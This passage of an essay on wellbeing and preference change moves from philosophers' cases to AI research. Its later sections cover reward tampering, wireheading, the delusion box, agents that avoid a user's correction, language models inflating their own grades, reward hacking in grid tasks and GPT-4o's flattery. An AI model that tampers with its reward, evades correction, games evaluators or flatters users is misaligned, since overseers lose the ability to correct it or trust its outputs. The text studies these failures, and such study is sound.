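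Dorsey could accept this verdict about the house. He considers a similar objection about passing whims and replies that if someone doesn't care whether he satisfies a preference or takes a pill to replace it, the preference may not reflect his values at all. He also allows that a person might have a weak reason to change a preference if doing so would improve her overall welfare. But Yu gives examples in which the reason seems strong. In one, a woman wants to be a violinist but has no musical talent, and would struggle to earn a living and lose her self-esteem. She could do very well as an engineer if she wanted to be one. In another, a man badly wants to be taller. He can't grow, so he would be much better off if he wanted to be the height he is. A weak reason would be enough for him, because his desire can't be satisfied, but the violinist needs a reason strong enough to outweigh her ambition.

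Yu explains the reaction to Faith differently. Faith probably has other desires that the example doesn't mention, such as keeping the desires central to who she is, living a meaningful life and not having anyone alter her mind artificially. The pill would frustrate some of these, so a desire theorist can advise her to take the tests without changing the theory. The explanation also fits the example of Riesen, who has no deep wish to remain a lover of white houses and loses nothing if his preference is replaced. On this explanation, Faith's case doesn't support a general rule against changing one's preferences. If she had no objection to becoming a different sort of person, the pill would be much harder to criticise.

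### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Circumstances can have an effect similar to Faith's pill. A girl whose community forbids women to study may stop wanting to study. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that people adjust to the options open to them. Dialysis patients who come to expect less from life may be another example.

On Bykvist's rule, if the girl comes to favour the life her community allows her, that life is good for her. It could even be better for her than a life in which she studied but always wanted more. Dorsey can say that the satisfaction she would get from adapting gives her no reason to adapt. That reply helps only if she already wanted to study. If she grew up never imagining it, she has no earlier preference for him to appeal to.

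Adaptation isn't always bad. It seems sensible for the man to accept his height, and it would be cruel to tell someone with an incurable illness to keep wanting what she can't have. The philosopher Alexandra Zinke discusses the same problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that most satisfies people's preferences. She argues that it can be right to satisfy people by changing what they want, but that changing all their preferences at once would not necessarily be right. It is difficult to find a principle that separates the acceptable cases from the others.

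The girl's case differs from the man's partly because other people could let her study. That is a reason to blame them even if she is content, but it doesn't settle whether her contentment makes her life good for her. An objective-list theorist can say that she is missing something valuable, such as knowledge, whether she wants it or not. A desire theorist has to either find fault with how she acquired her preferences or accept that an unjust society can sometimes leave its victims fairly well off.

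### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The people in Bykvist's examples know exactly how each choice would change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this is impossible for some of the most important choices. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, as with the taste of an unfamiliar fruit. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her preferences in ways she can't predict. Becoming a parent may be transformative in both ways.

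This is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul thinks both numbers must rest on evidence. Someone who has never had a child can collect plenty of evidence about other parents, but in Paul's view she can't know what having her own child would be like for her. If the decision depends mainly on that, she has no value to multiply.

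Paul suggests that she could instead decide by whether she wants to discover what having a child is like and who she would become. She may value this discovery whether or not it turns out to be pleasant. Paul calls the value of such a discovery *revelatory value*.

In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen replies that discovering what an experience is like is worth too little to settle such a choice. In his example, learning what it is like to be a parent is worth 10 to him, and never learning what it is like to remain childless is worth −5. His life without a child would be worth between 20 and 60, but the experience of having one could be worth anything from −100 to 100.

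| | Value of what he discovers | Value of the life that follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a child | 10 − 5 = +5 | −100 to 100 |
| Stays childless | 5 − 10 = −5 | 20 to 60 |

Discovery favours having a child by 10 points, but the value of the experience itself could vary by 200. Kauppinen concludes that nobody should have a child just to find out whether she loves or hates it. He also points out that people who stay childless discover something too, namely what it is like to grow old without children. (Paul told him that she does not fully endorse the view that discovery is enough to justify a major choice, although he thinks the book suggests it.)

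Kauppinen is still optimistic about making these choices rationally. He argues that an experience, considered purely as an experience, is good for someone only insofar as it contributes to her happiness, so she doesn't need to know exactly what it will be like. Kauppinen has only the vaguest idea of how durian tastes, but he is sure that eating it would be less horrible than having a tooth pulled and less enjoyable than winning a Nobel Prize. He also infers from the impact bias that when a choice is hard, both options will probably make people about equally happy in the long run. The dispute over forecasting errors makes this inference less secure, and an average is little help in predicting the happiness of a parent whose experience turns out to be unusual.

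He mainly argues that other things, including achievement, friendship and meaning, matter more than how a life feels. He says that people should ask how a choice would fit into the story of their lives. The painter Paul Gauguin couldn't know what leaving his family for Tahiti would be like. But he could know that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one, and he could estimate his chances of succeeding in each place. Someone might likewise have a child as the next stage of a relationship, or stay childless to devote herself to a cause.

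This is a good answer if achievement and relationships are good for people whatever they come to want. It is less useful to someone who thinks that preferences determine what is good for a person, because parenthood may change how much she cares about her relationship or her cause. She would know which goods each life contains, but not whether to rank them by her present preferences or by the ones she would have as a parent.

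### Giving each self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person whose choice may change her preferences should take a weighted average of how much her past, present and possible future selves each value the way her life goes. He faced such a choice himself, having tried for over ten years to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike given his present preferences, but he had seen some of his friends become parents and start to value time with their children more.

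If s is one complete way things might turn out, its value for her decision is

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s).

U₁(s) is the value, or utility, that she gives to that outcome at time 1, and so on for her later selves. The weights α are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The value of an option a is then

V(a) = Σ P(s, if she chooses a) × U(s),

where P is the probability she now gives to each outcome. She should choose the option with the highest V.

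Pettigrew uses only the chooser's present probabilities because all her selves aim at the truth in forming beliefs, and her present beliefs can already take account of what she knows about her other selves. Values have no such shared aim, at least if they are subjective. A later self who has to live with the decision could complain if nobody had considered her values.

Like Bykvist, Pettigrew does not count a possible future self's preferences about lives in which that self never exists. But the person's past and present selves exist whatever she chooses, so their preferences about every option count. Her present preferences therefore have some influence, whereas under Bykvist's rule they have none.

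The weights can decide the result. One of Pettigrew's examples is about oppression, and it shows how his theory treats adaptive preferences. A woman can work to make her society somewhat less oppressive, or accept it and let her values adapt until she approves of it. Pettigrew uses letters for the utilities, and these numbers fit his description:

| | Past self | Present self | Later self |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
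| She works for change | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| She accepts and adapts | 2 | 2 | 9 |

If each self has a weight of one third, working for change is worth 4 and adapting is worth (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.3, so she should adapt. If her present self has a weight of one half and the others have a quarter each, adapting is worth 0.5 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.75, which is less than 4, so she should work for change. Only the weights differ between the two calculations; the society and her feelings are the same. With these utilities, she should adapt whenever her later self's weight is above two sevenths (about 0.29).

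Pettigrew calls this sort of recommendation monstrous in some cases. He considers giving no weight to a self whose values are unacceptable, such as one who has come to approve of oppression, but thinks this would miss milder cases. He cites research suggesting that training as a police officer makes people value conformity more, and imagines Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. The conservation job suits her present values, but police work would suit the values it would give her slightly better. Joining the police isn't monstrous, but people might say she had sold out if she gave up her values just to have ones that are easier to satisfy.

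He therefore suggests that it is often reasonable to give more weight to the present self and to other selves with similar values. Only the values relevant to the decision need to be similar. If Aneri and her future self disagree about whether the novelist George Eliot should be prime minister, that is no reason to discount her future self's views about police work.

This protects people from selling out, but it can also protect values they would do better to lose. A bigot who could become tolerant by moving to a new city would give little weight to his tolerant future self, because that self's values are far from his own. Someone has to judge whose values are better before a formula can treat the bigot differently from the woman in the oppressive society. In Pettigrew's proposal, that judgement enters when the person using the formula chooses the weights.

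### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make a difficult choice because they predict they will be glad they made it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued that this can be bad reasoning, using the example of a young woman deciding whether to become pregnant. Pettigrew describes a related case in which Deborah has decided to have a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and her child will not face that risk.

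Deborah now strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love her child so much that she would not swap that child for any other, including the healthier one she would have had later. She can correctly predict that she would then be glad she didn't wait. It would be terrible reasoning to conclude from that prediction that she shouldn't wait.

Her prediction doesn't even give her a reason to conceive now rather than wait, because if she waits she will presumably love the child she has later and be glad she waited. She faces the same situation as the philosopher who could become a fiddler, except that one of her options is plainly worse.

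Her later gladness would be a poor reason for a choice even if only that choice led to it, because it would come from her attachment to a particular child, and that attachment doesn't exist yet. A mother who loves her son can reasonably be glad that he was born without thinking that she was right to ignore the virus. Her feelings would be no evidence that the risk of cancer mattered less than she had thought.

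In another of Yu's examples, someone prefers Japanese food but would love Burmese food if she tried it. She would be glad she had tried it because of how it tastes, so her gladness would be evidence of something that was true of the food before she ordered it. A person who expects to be glad about a choice should therefore ask why. If the reason is something good about the option that she can't appreciate yet, the prediction is useful evidence. But if the option would make her glad by creating an attachment or a standard, she would probably feel the same after a bad choice.

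Someone might tell the woman in the drug example that she will be glad she took the drug, but she would need to know whether that would be because the experience was worth having or because the drug makes people want more of it and think well of whatever led them to it. Deborah's case also involves her child's interests, so it can't show by itself that later gladness is irrelevant to a person's own good. On Bykvist's rule, the drug user's approval of her life would make that life good for her, however she came to approve of it.

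### When illness has removed the present preference

In most of these cases the chooser starts with a preference that the choice might replace. Heathwood ends his paper with a patient who has no such preference. Steven has major depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely and permanently. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold, and will stay there for life. Because of his depression, he doesn't care what the weather is like, what weather he will prefer, or whether he will get the weather he prefers.

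It seems obvious that Steven should take the drug that will make him like the cold. Bykvist's rule supports this, because he would then favour his life in Fargo more. Pettigrew's formula does too, as long as Steven's later selves have some weight, since his present self is indifferent. Heathwood argues that Dorsey can't agree, because Steven would like the cold only if he took the drug, and so on Dorsey's view that liking can't count in favour of taking it. Dorsey might reply with his suggestion that a gain in overall welfare gives a person a weak reason, which would be enough here because Steven has no reason against taking the drug.

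The answer could change if we knew more about Steven's past. Suppose he loved hot summers before he became ill. That alone makes little difference, because he will be in Fargo, without hot summers, whichever drug he takes. But suppose he had also thought of this love as part of who he was and had hoped never to lose it. Then the drug that makes him like the cold would frustrate a wish he had about himself, much as the pill would frustrate Faith's. Bykvist's rule would ignore that wish unless Steven still had it after his recovery. Pettigrew would count the past self's values, and would have to decide how much weight to give them now that the illness has wiped them out.

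## What does an artificial agent do if it judges its future by its present goals?

Faith could take a pill that would change what she wanted. An artificial agent would have a similar option if it could edit the program that calculates its reward, and its designers can choose in advance how it will judge that option. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the choice as two sums. An agent making a plan at time k can try to maximise

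Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

or

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, and Θₜ is the settings of the agent's reward function at that time. R is the reward for that state under those settings. Both sums run over every time step after k until the task ends, and the agent averages over the possible outcomes.

With the first sum, the agent scores each future state by the reward function it will have when it gets there, so it chooses by predicted reward. With the second, it scores every future state by the reward function it has at time k, so it judges its future by its present goals. The sums are equal if the reward function never changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem, proposed the second approach in 2007 for an agent that could rewrite any part of its own code.

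### A chess player that can edit its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical, highly intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Its utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, depending on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1.

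The agent's behavior depends on how it values the future. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. (The name has little to do with hedonism about wellbeing, since the agent need not feel anything.) An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, however it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but recognizes that changing the function would change its behavior.

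Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so an average score of u per move is worth u ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10u in total. The agent averages 0.5 while it is trying to win. After the change it would have no reason to play well, and would average only 0.1 by its original function. These invented figures give the following values, counted from the first move after the change:

| Agent | Keeps its function | Changes it to "always 1" | What it does |
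| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its function |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, no plan can beat switching to a function that always returns the maximum. It could then play terribly and still get a perfect score. In the worst case it would care only about staying switched on, which could make it hard to stop, but it might instead not mind being shut down. The ignorant agent has no wish to change itself, but no reason to avoid doing so either, so it might damage its own program by accident.

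The realistic agent may still edit itself, for example to run faster. But if it starts by choosing optimally, every later version will also choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It leaves that function alone because the result of changing it would be bad by its present standards. Byrnes gave the same reason for why an agent won't short the wire to its reward circuit.

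The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, and that these changes don't directly affect what the agent observes or how any utility function scores events. Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well, because they measure performance by the same original utility function that the agent maximises. The ignorant agent is the more informative case. It judges everything by its present goals but can still ruin its chances of achieving them, because it doesn't predict how it would behave after a change to itself.

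### Rocks and diamonds

The original function might also be the wrong one. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The reward at each step is

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal),

and each setting is either +1 or −1. The user wants +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with these the wrong way round. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings itself.

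| What is in the goal area | Reward the user intends | Reward at the start | Reward with both settings at +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rock | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| One diamond | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | +2 |

An agent that maximises the first sum will switch both settings to +1 and collect everything, because it scores the result by the function it will have after tampering.

An agent that uses the second sum has no such reason to tamper, but its behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later choices. If it takes into account that it would collect diamonds after being corrected, it will walk around the user to avoid being corrected, leave the settings alone and collect rocks. This is the best it can do by its starting function, but the user wanted diamonds.

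If the agent ignores the effect of a correction on its later choices, it will end up collecting diamonds. It first heads for the rocks, and because the user is on the direct route, it has no reason to make a detour. The user then corrects its settings, which changes its goal to collecting diamonds. This result depends partly on the layout of the grid. If the user had been standing in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there and would have kept collecting rocks.

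### Resisting correction or planning inconsistently

Everitt and colleagues call these two designs *TI-considering* and *TI-ignoring*. TI stands for time-inconsistency, in which an agent's later choices undo its earlier ones because its goal has changed. The TI-considering agent is the same as the realistic agent. The TI-ignoring agent closely resembles the ignorant one, so what looked like a defect in the chess example can be useful when people need to correct a mistake.

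An agent that considers how its goals might change has a reason to resist the change. If its designers try to correct a bad goal they gave it, it will count the correction as a loss. The 2016 paper adds that a realistic agent designed to learn its goal gradually will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. It might also delete a routine that makes it try random actions, since these usually lower its expected score. Without them, though, it may never find out that its picture of the world is wrong.

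An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function accepts correction but can waste a lot of effort. It might spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and, after the user corrects it, another hour pushing them out to make room for diamonds. It is like the boy who buys a non-refundable roller coaster ticket and, as a man, stays at home. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

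Designers may make this choice without realising it. Two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, estimate the value of an action differently. SARSA bases its estimate on what the agent actually does next, so a later change in the agent's behaviour can affect the estimate. Q-learning calculates its estimate as if the agent will next do whatever now seems best. According to analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite, some versions of SARSA may naturally account for future changes of goal, while Q-learning may not.

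Both designs also depend on the reward function being private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other agents could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. A TI-considering agent might also change its function just to see how the user reacted, if it could learn something useful about the world from the reaction.

### The delusion box

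A stable goal does little to prevent cheating if the goal is to receive a certain signal. The realistic chess player won't rewrite its utility function, but it might hack the chess program to report a win. Its unchanged utility function would assign maximum utility to the false report.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study this possibility with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*. All the agent's observations pass through the box first, and the agent can program it to change them in any way. They ask which of four ideal agents would use the box.

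An agent that wants reward would program the box to report the maximum, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Doing without it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent gets full reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 ÷ (2 − r).

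If r is 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is to observe a certain result would use the box too, if faking the observation is quicker than achieving the result. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly would also use it, to make them easy to predict. But they argue that an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment would not, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a person taking drugs, but point out that the agent, unlike the person, can still reason and receive information about the world.

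### Hibbard's reply

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes a moment when his dogs are out of sight. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, and a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him. He proposes building agents that work the same way. The agent first uses its observations and actions to learn a model of the world, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model.

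In one of his two worked examples, a value in the environment is either true or false, and the agent scores a point each time it correctly guesses the next value. The value stays the same for four steps, then the environment picks a new one at random. An agent that watches the value is certain to get three guesses in four right and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875 points per guess. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it loses track of the value and averages 0.5, so faking them would make it worse at achieving its goal.

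Hibbard also proves that an agent won't change its utility function, assuming it changes itself only for a definite improvement. (Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents removes that assumption.) But his case against the delusion box rests on examples rather than a general proof. His argument depends on the agent needing fresh information, and he acknowledges that in a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing more by looking.

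In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) applies the idea to himself. He doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine because he foresees that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now. The woman in the drug example could explain her −20 the same way. This explains well how someone can refuse a reward she believes in, but it doesn't show that her present values are the right ones to use, since the same explanation also fits the agent that walked around the user to collect rocks.

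Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two kinds of agent to people deciding whether to enter Nozick's experience machine. An agent that maximises reward would enter, and one that maximises utility in Hibbard's sense would refuse. The main difficulty they identify with Hibbard's proposal is that someone has to write a utility function that takes the agent's model of the world as its input. If that model is spread across a neural network, the agent's designers may not know how to read it. Hibbard's own example is the goal of keeping John Smith healthy, which requires the agent's model to contain something that matches both John Smith and his health.

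Even if a utility function is correctly matched to the agent's beliefs, the match can fail as the agent learns. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a patient is well and stores this as (0.9, 0.1), where the first number is the probability of "well". If further training reversed the order, the same belief would become (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that still used the first number would treat a healthy patient as a sick one, even though neither the function nor the patient had changed.

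### What these results assume

The second sum requires the agent to work out R(Sₜ; Θₖ) for states that don't exist yet. Everitt and colleagues can assume the agent is able to do this because their reward function is a program, which an agent with access to it can run on any state it imagines. If the reward comes from a person pressing a button, there may be no program to run, and the agent Byrnes describes has none either. Byrnes's agent may still refuse to tamper, but the theorem about realistic agents doesn't guarantee that it will. A realistic agent's standard of judgement stays fixed while it plans, but a single experience can change the value function that Byrnes's agent uses to judge its plans.

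To judge its future by its present goals, an agent also needs to make plans. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach as suited to agents that simulate the results of different policies and score them with the current or initial reward function. Many trained systems have no separate part that does this. Developers also often freeze a system before they release it, so it receives no reward in use. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", but they consider it useful because the system still acts as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training.

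During training, a system can also come to exploit its reward without comparing any futures, because the training algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely whether or not the system's present goals would favour the change.

### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a model controls its own reward. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and used 100 examples of a task. After each round, the algorithm made the model's response more likely if that response had earned more reward than the recent average.

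There were three versions of the training:

| Version | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest version tests whether models overrate their work even when they gain nothing by it. It uses the same prompts as Selfgrade, so if models inflate their grades more in Selfgrade, the difference should come from the link between the grade and the reward.

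On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control version, both were about 0.20. The models' grades for their summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest. Well over half of the inflation in Selfgrade was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and giving the models control of their reward added roughly 0.37. Grades for film reviews were inflated much less, by about 0.20 in Selfgrade. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

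The poor summaries are unsurprising, since the Selfgrade version gave no reward for good ones. Africa and Ting prove that if an action always brings the maximum reward and honest work always brings less, the best policy is to choose that action every time. But the training algorithm would favour high grades whether or not the model understood what the grades did. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training produces wireheading, and very weak evidence that either model wanted reward. Africa and Ting point out that they tested only two small models and one simple form of cheating, and that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy it.

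In later experiments, models could not write down a high grade and had to produce answers that a judge would approve. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a model that learned from its own evaluations of its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply as its reward kept rising, because it had found ways to get wrong solutions approved. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented the drop in accuracy.

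Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found no such early improvement. He trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed, and rewarded them according to their own verdicts on their answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%, so by the end at least 74% of all answers were wrong but accepted. Zhou explains that a judge that has no correct answer to compare with rates how plausible an answer looks. Models that could reason at length might be better judges.

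In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted an older set of grid tasks to test language models. In some tasks, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures how well it does what the designers wanted. On a task where an agent can exploit its own observations instead of watering tomatoes, GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao did not tell the models what the tasks were for, so some low scores may reflect confusion. They also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. This raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it, because the models settled on the first strategy they found that earned reward.

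Another task measures whether an agent lets itself be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on it, with a hidden score of about 41, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. The score therefore doesn't show that it was willing to be stopped. It walked straight onto the square and, after being shut down, concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

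## What should an AI system learn if it is to act for a person's good?

An artificial agent that protects its present goals will keep pursuing them even if its designers chose badly. Instead of writing the goals by hand, designers can use *value learning*, in which a system infers what people value and acts on it. But a person's choices, moods, later opinions and better-informed opinions may all suggest different values. Suppose the woman in the drug example has an AI assistant that could order the drug for her, encourage her to try it or leave the subject alone. What the assistant does will depend on which kind of evidence about her values it learned from.

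### Choices and stated preferences

Choices are the easiest to observe. A system can record what someone buys, or ask her which of two answers she prefers. It then needs a theory of how her choices relate to her values. A common one, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes slip:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)]).

P(c) is the probability that she picks option c, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random.

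Suppose that taking the drug has a utility of −20 for the woman, refusing it has a utility of 0, and β is 0.1. She would accept the drug with a probability of e⁻² ÷ (e⁻² + 1), or about 12%. An assistant that knew β could estimate the utility of −20 from how often she refused, and decide not to give her the drug.

But with refusal fixed at 0, her behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the utility of the drug. A β of −0.1 and a utility of +20 predict exactly the same refusals, but they describe a woman who wants the drug and keeps choosing against her own wishes. An assistant that believed this description would order the drug. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out such theories. Designers therefore have to tell the system something about how people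 make mistakes, because it can't learn this from choices alone.

People sometimes choose against their wishes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray of five. A system that learned only from this test would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

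Asking people what they want helps, but an addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it, and her answer may depend on the wording of the question. Someone who dreads an operation far more than she should may sincerely say that she doesn't want it, even if it would do her good. An assistant that acted on her answer would help her avoid it.

### Momentary reward

A system could instead learn from how people feel or respond at the time, using plentiful data such as mood reports, clicks or thumbs-up ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally treat engagement, such as clicks, as the reward. But people click on a headline before reading the article, so clickbait can raise engagement at first and later make users trust the recommendations less.

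How this kind of assistant handles the drug depends on what it measures. If it measures the woman's mood for the six hours the drug lasts, it will order the drug. If it measures her mood for the next two weeks, the flat days afterwards could outweigh the ecstatic evening. If it measures only whether she likes its replies, it gives no weight to what happens to her, and it would praise her attitude to the drug whether she sounded repelled or tempted.

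ChatGPT developed a fault of this kind in 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then its default model, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May, the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The results of the usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

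OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much damage the ratings did by themselves. But the case shows how hard the fault can be to detect, since a trial that measures whether users like a chatbot will tend to favour one that flatters them. This sort of failure can also happen without a human judge, as it did in Zhou's self-grading models.

### Judgements made after the consequences

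If people give their ratings too early, a system could wait until they know how things turned out, but waiting is slow and training needs many ratings. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a shortcut, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which people see a simulation of what would happen after an answer before they judge it. This modifies the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the answers they favour more likely.

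Suppose a shopper asks whether a laptop will run a certain program, and the assistant doesn't know. A confident "yes" will please her more than "I can't tell". But if she first sees a simulation in which the laptop arrives and the program won't start, she will probably prefer the honest answer.

*RLHS* tested the method on three tasks in which an AI system acts as a consultant, and in experiments with people. The models it trained left users better off than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. The paper also found some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another. These results are encouraging for advice whose consequences soon become clear, but *RLHS* acknowledges that in more complicated cases a simple simulation may miss effects that develop over many stages.

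Hindsight works well for the shopper because seeing how her purchase turns out gives her more information without changing what she wants from a laptop. Taking the drug would give the woman more information too, but it would also change her standards. An assistant that learned from her opinion after ten doses, when she would rate the drug at about 69, would favour giving her the ten doses. Her opinion a year after quitting might be very different, and hindsight feedback gives designers no way to choose between the two.

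### Idealised preferences

The last possibility is to learn a person's idealised preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's influential 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, concerns what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Such preferences face objections as a theory of wellbeing, and nobody can observe them.

A system would have to start from real choices and opinions and correct them using a theory of human error, so it would face the same difficulty as a system that learns from choices. It will conclude that the woman's ideal self wants the drug if it treats her aversion as a prejudice that experience would cure, or that her ideal self would refuse if it treats the cravings of experienced users as the distortion. Either way, its answer depends largely on its assumptions about error. The woman would also find the answer hard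 to dispute, because the system can dismiss her objections as more evidence of her ignorance.

There may not even be a single answer. Sotala points out that when someone resolves a moral dilemma, the intuitions she decides against may weaken and so influence the next dilemma less. Her final values could then depend on the order in which she considered the dilemmas.

### Looking for values in the brain

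Sotala hopes to make the target more definite by asking what human values are. He suggests that they are concepts for situations where a person has received reward, and that she comes to value these concepts for their own sake. The good or bad feeling attached to each concept, which he calls *affect*, would then hold at least part of her brain's value function.

As support, he describes an artificial agent that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it came to represent some screens similarly because they were about equally valuable, even though they looked different. This shows that learning from reward can produce something like concepts organised by value, but it is only weak evidence about how human brains work.

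Under his proposal, a value learner would learn what a person's brain treats as rewarding, map her concepts and the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how much reward she would get from living with it, and therefore how she would come to value it. For the woman and her drug, the map gives −20 but the reward estimate gives +80. The system would not choose the drug for her as long as it used the estimate only when the map was unclear.

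As a safeguard, Sotala would also have the system check whether its plans are acceptable under the person's existing values, so it could not rewrite her mind to give her more reward unless she agreed. This would stop the assistant from slipping the drug into her tea. But he would allow it to nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy if her present values permit this, so the safeguard gives little protection to someone who is easily persuaded.

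The map would also contain fears and hang-ups. Sotala describes how someone afraid of snakes may first refuse trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation where she might be invited to go. A system reading her affect would find strong negative feelings about meeting friends, and it might help her avoid seeing them. Sotala admits that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and that it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. He also concentrates on liking rather than wanting, because things people only want may be closer to compulsions, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

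Seth Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* makes a similar proposal in reinforcement learning terms. Many learning systems have an *actor*, which chooses what to do, and a *critic*, which supplies the value function. Herd suggests a person's preferences are largely her critic's estimates, even for something as abstract as freedom. He thinks an AI system built this way would be easier to control. Its designers could prompt it to think about human flourishing, then raise the value its critic gives to whatever it is thinking about. He accepts that they would still have to decide what they want, find out how the system represents it and prevent the system's values from drifting.

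A commenter objected, with his own version of the drug example, that heroin would greatly excite his reward circuitry, but that this circuitry alone lacks information needed to learn his values. Herd replied that the critic also gives a very negative value to living as an addict, which is why he avoids heroin himself.

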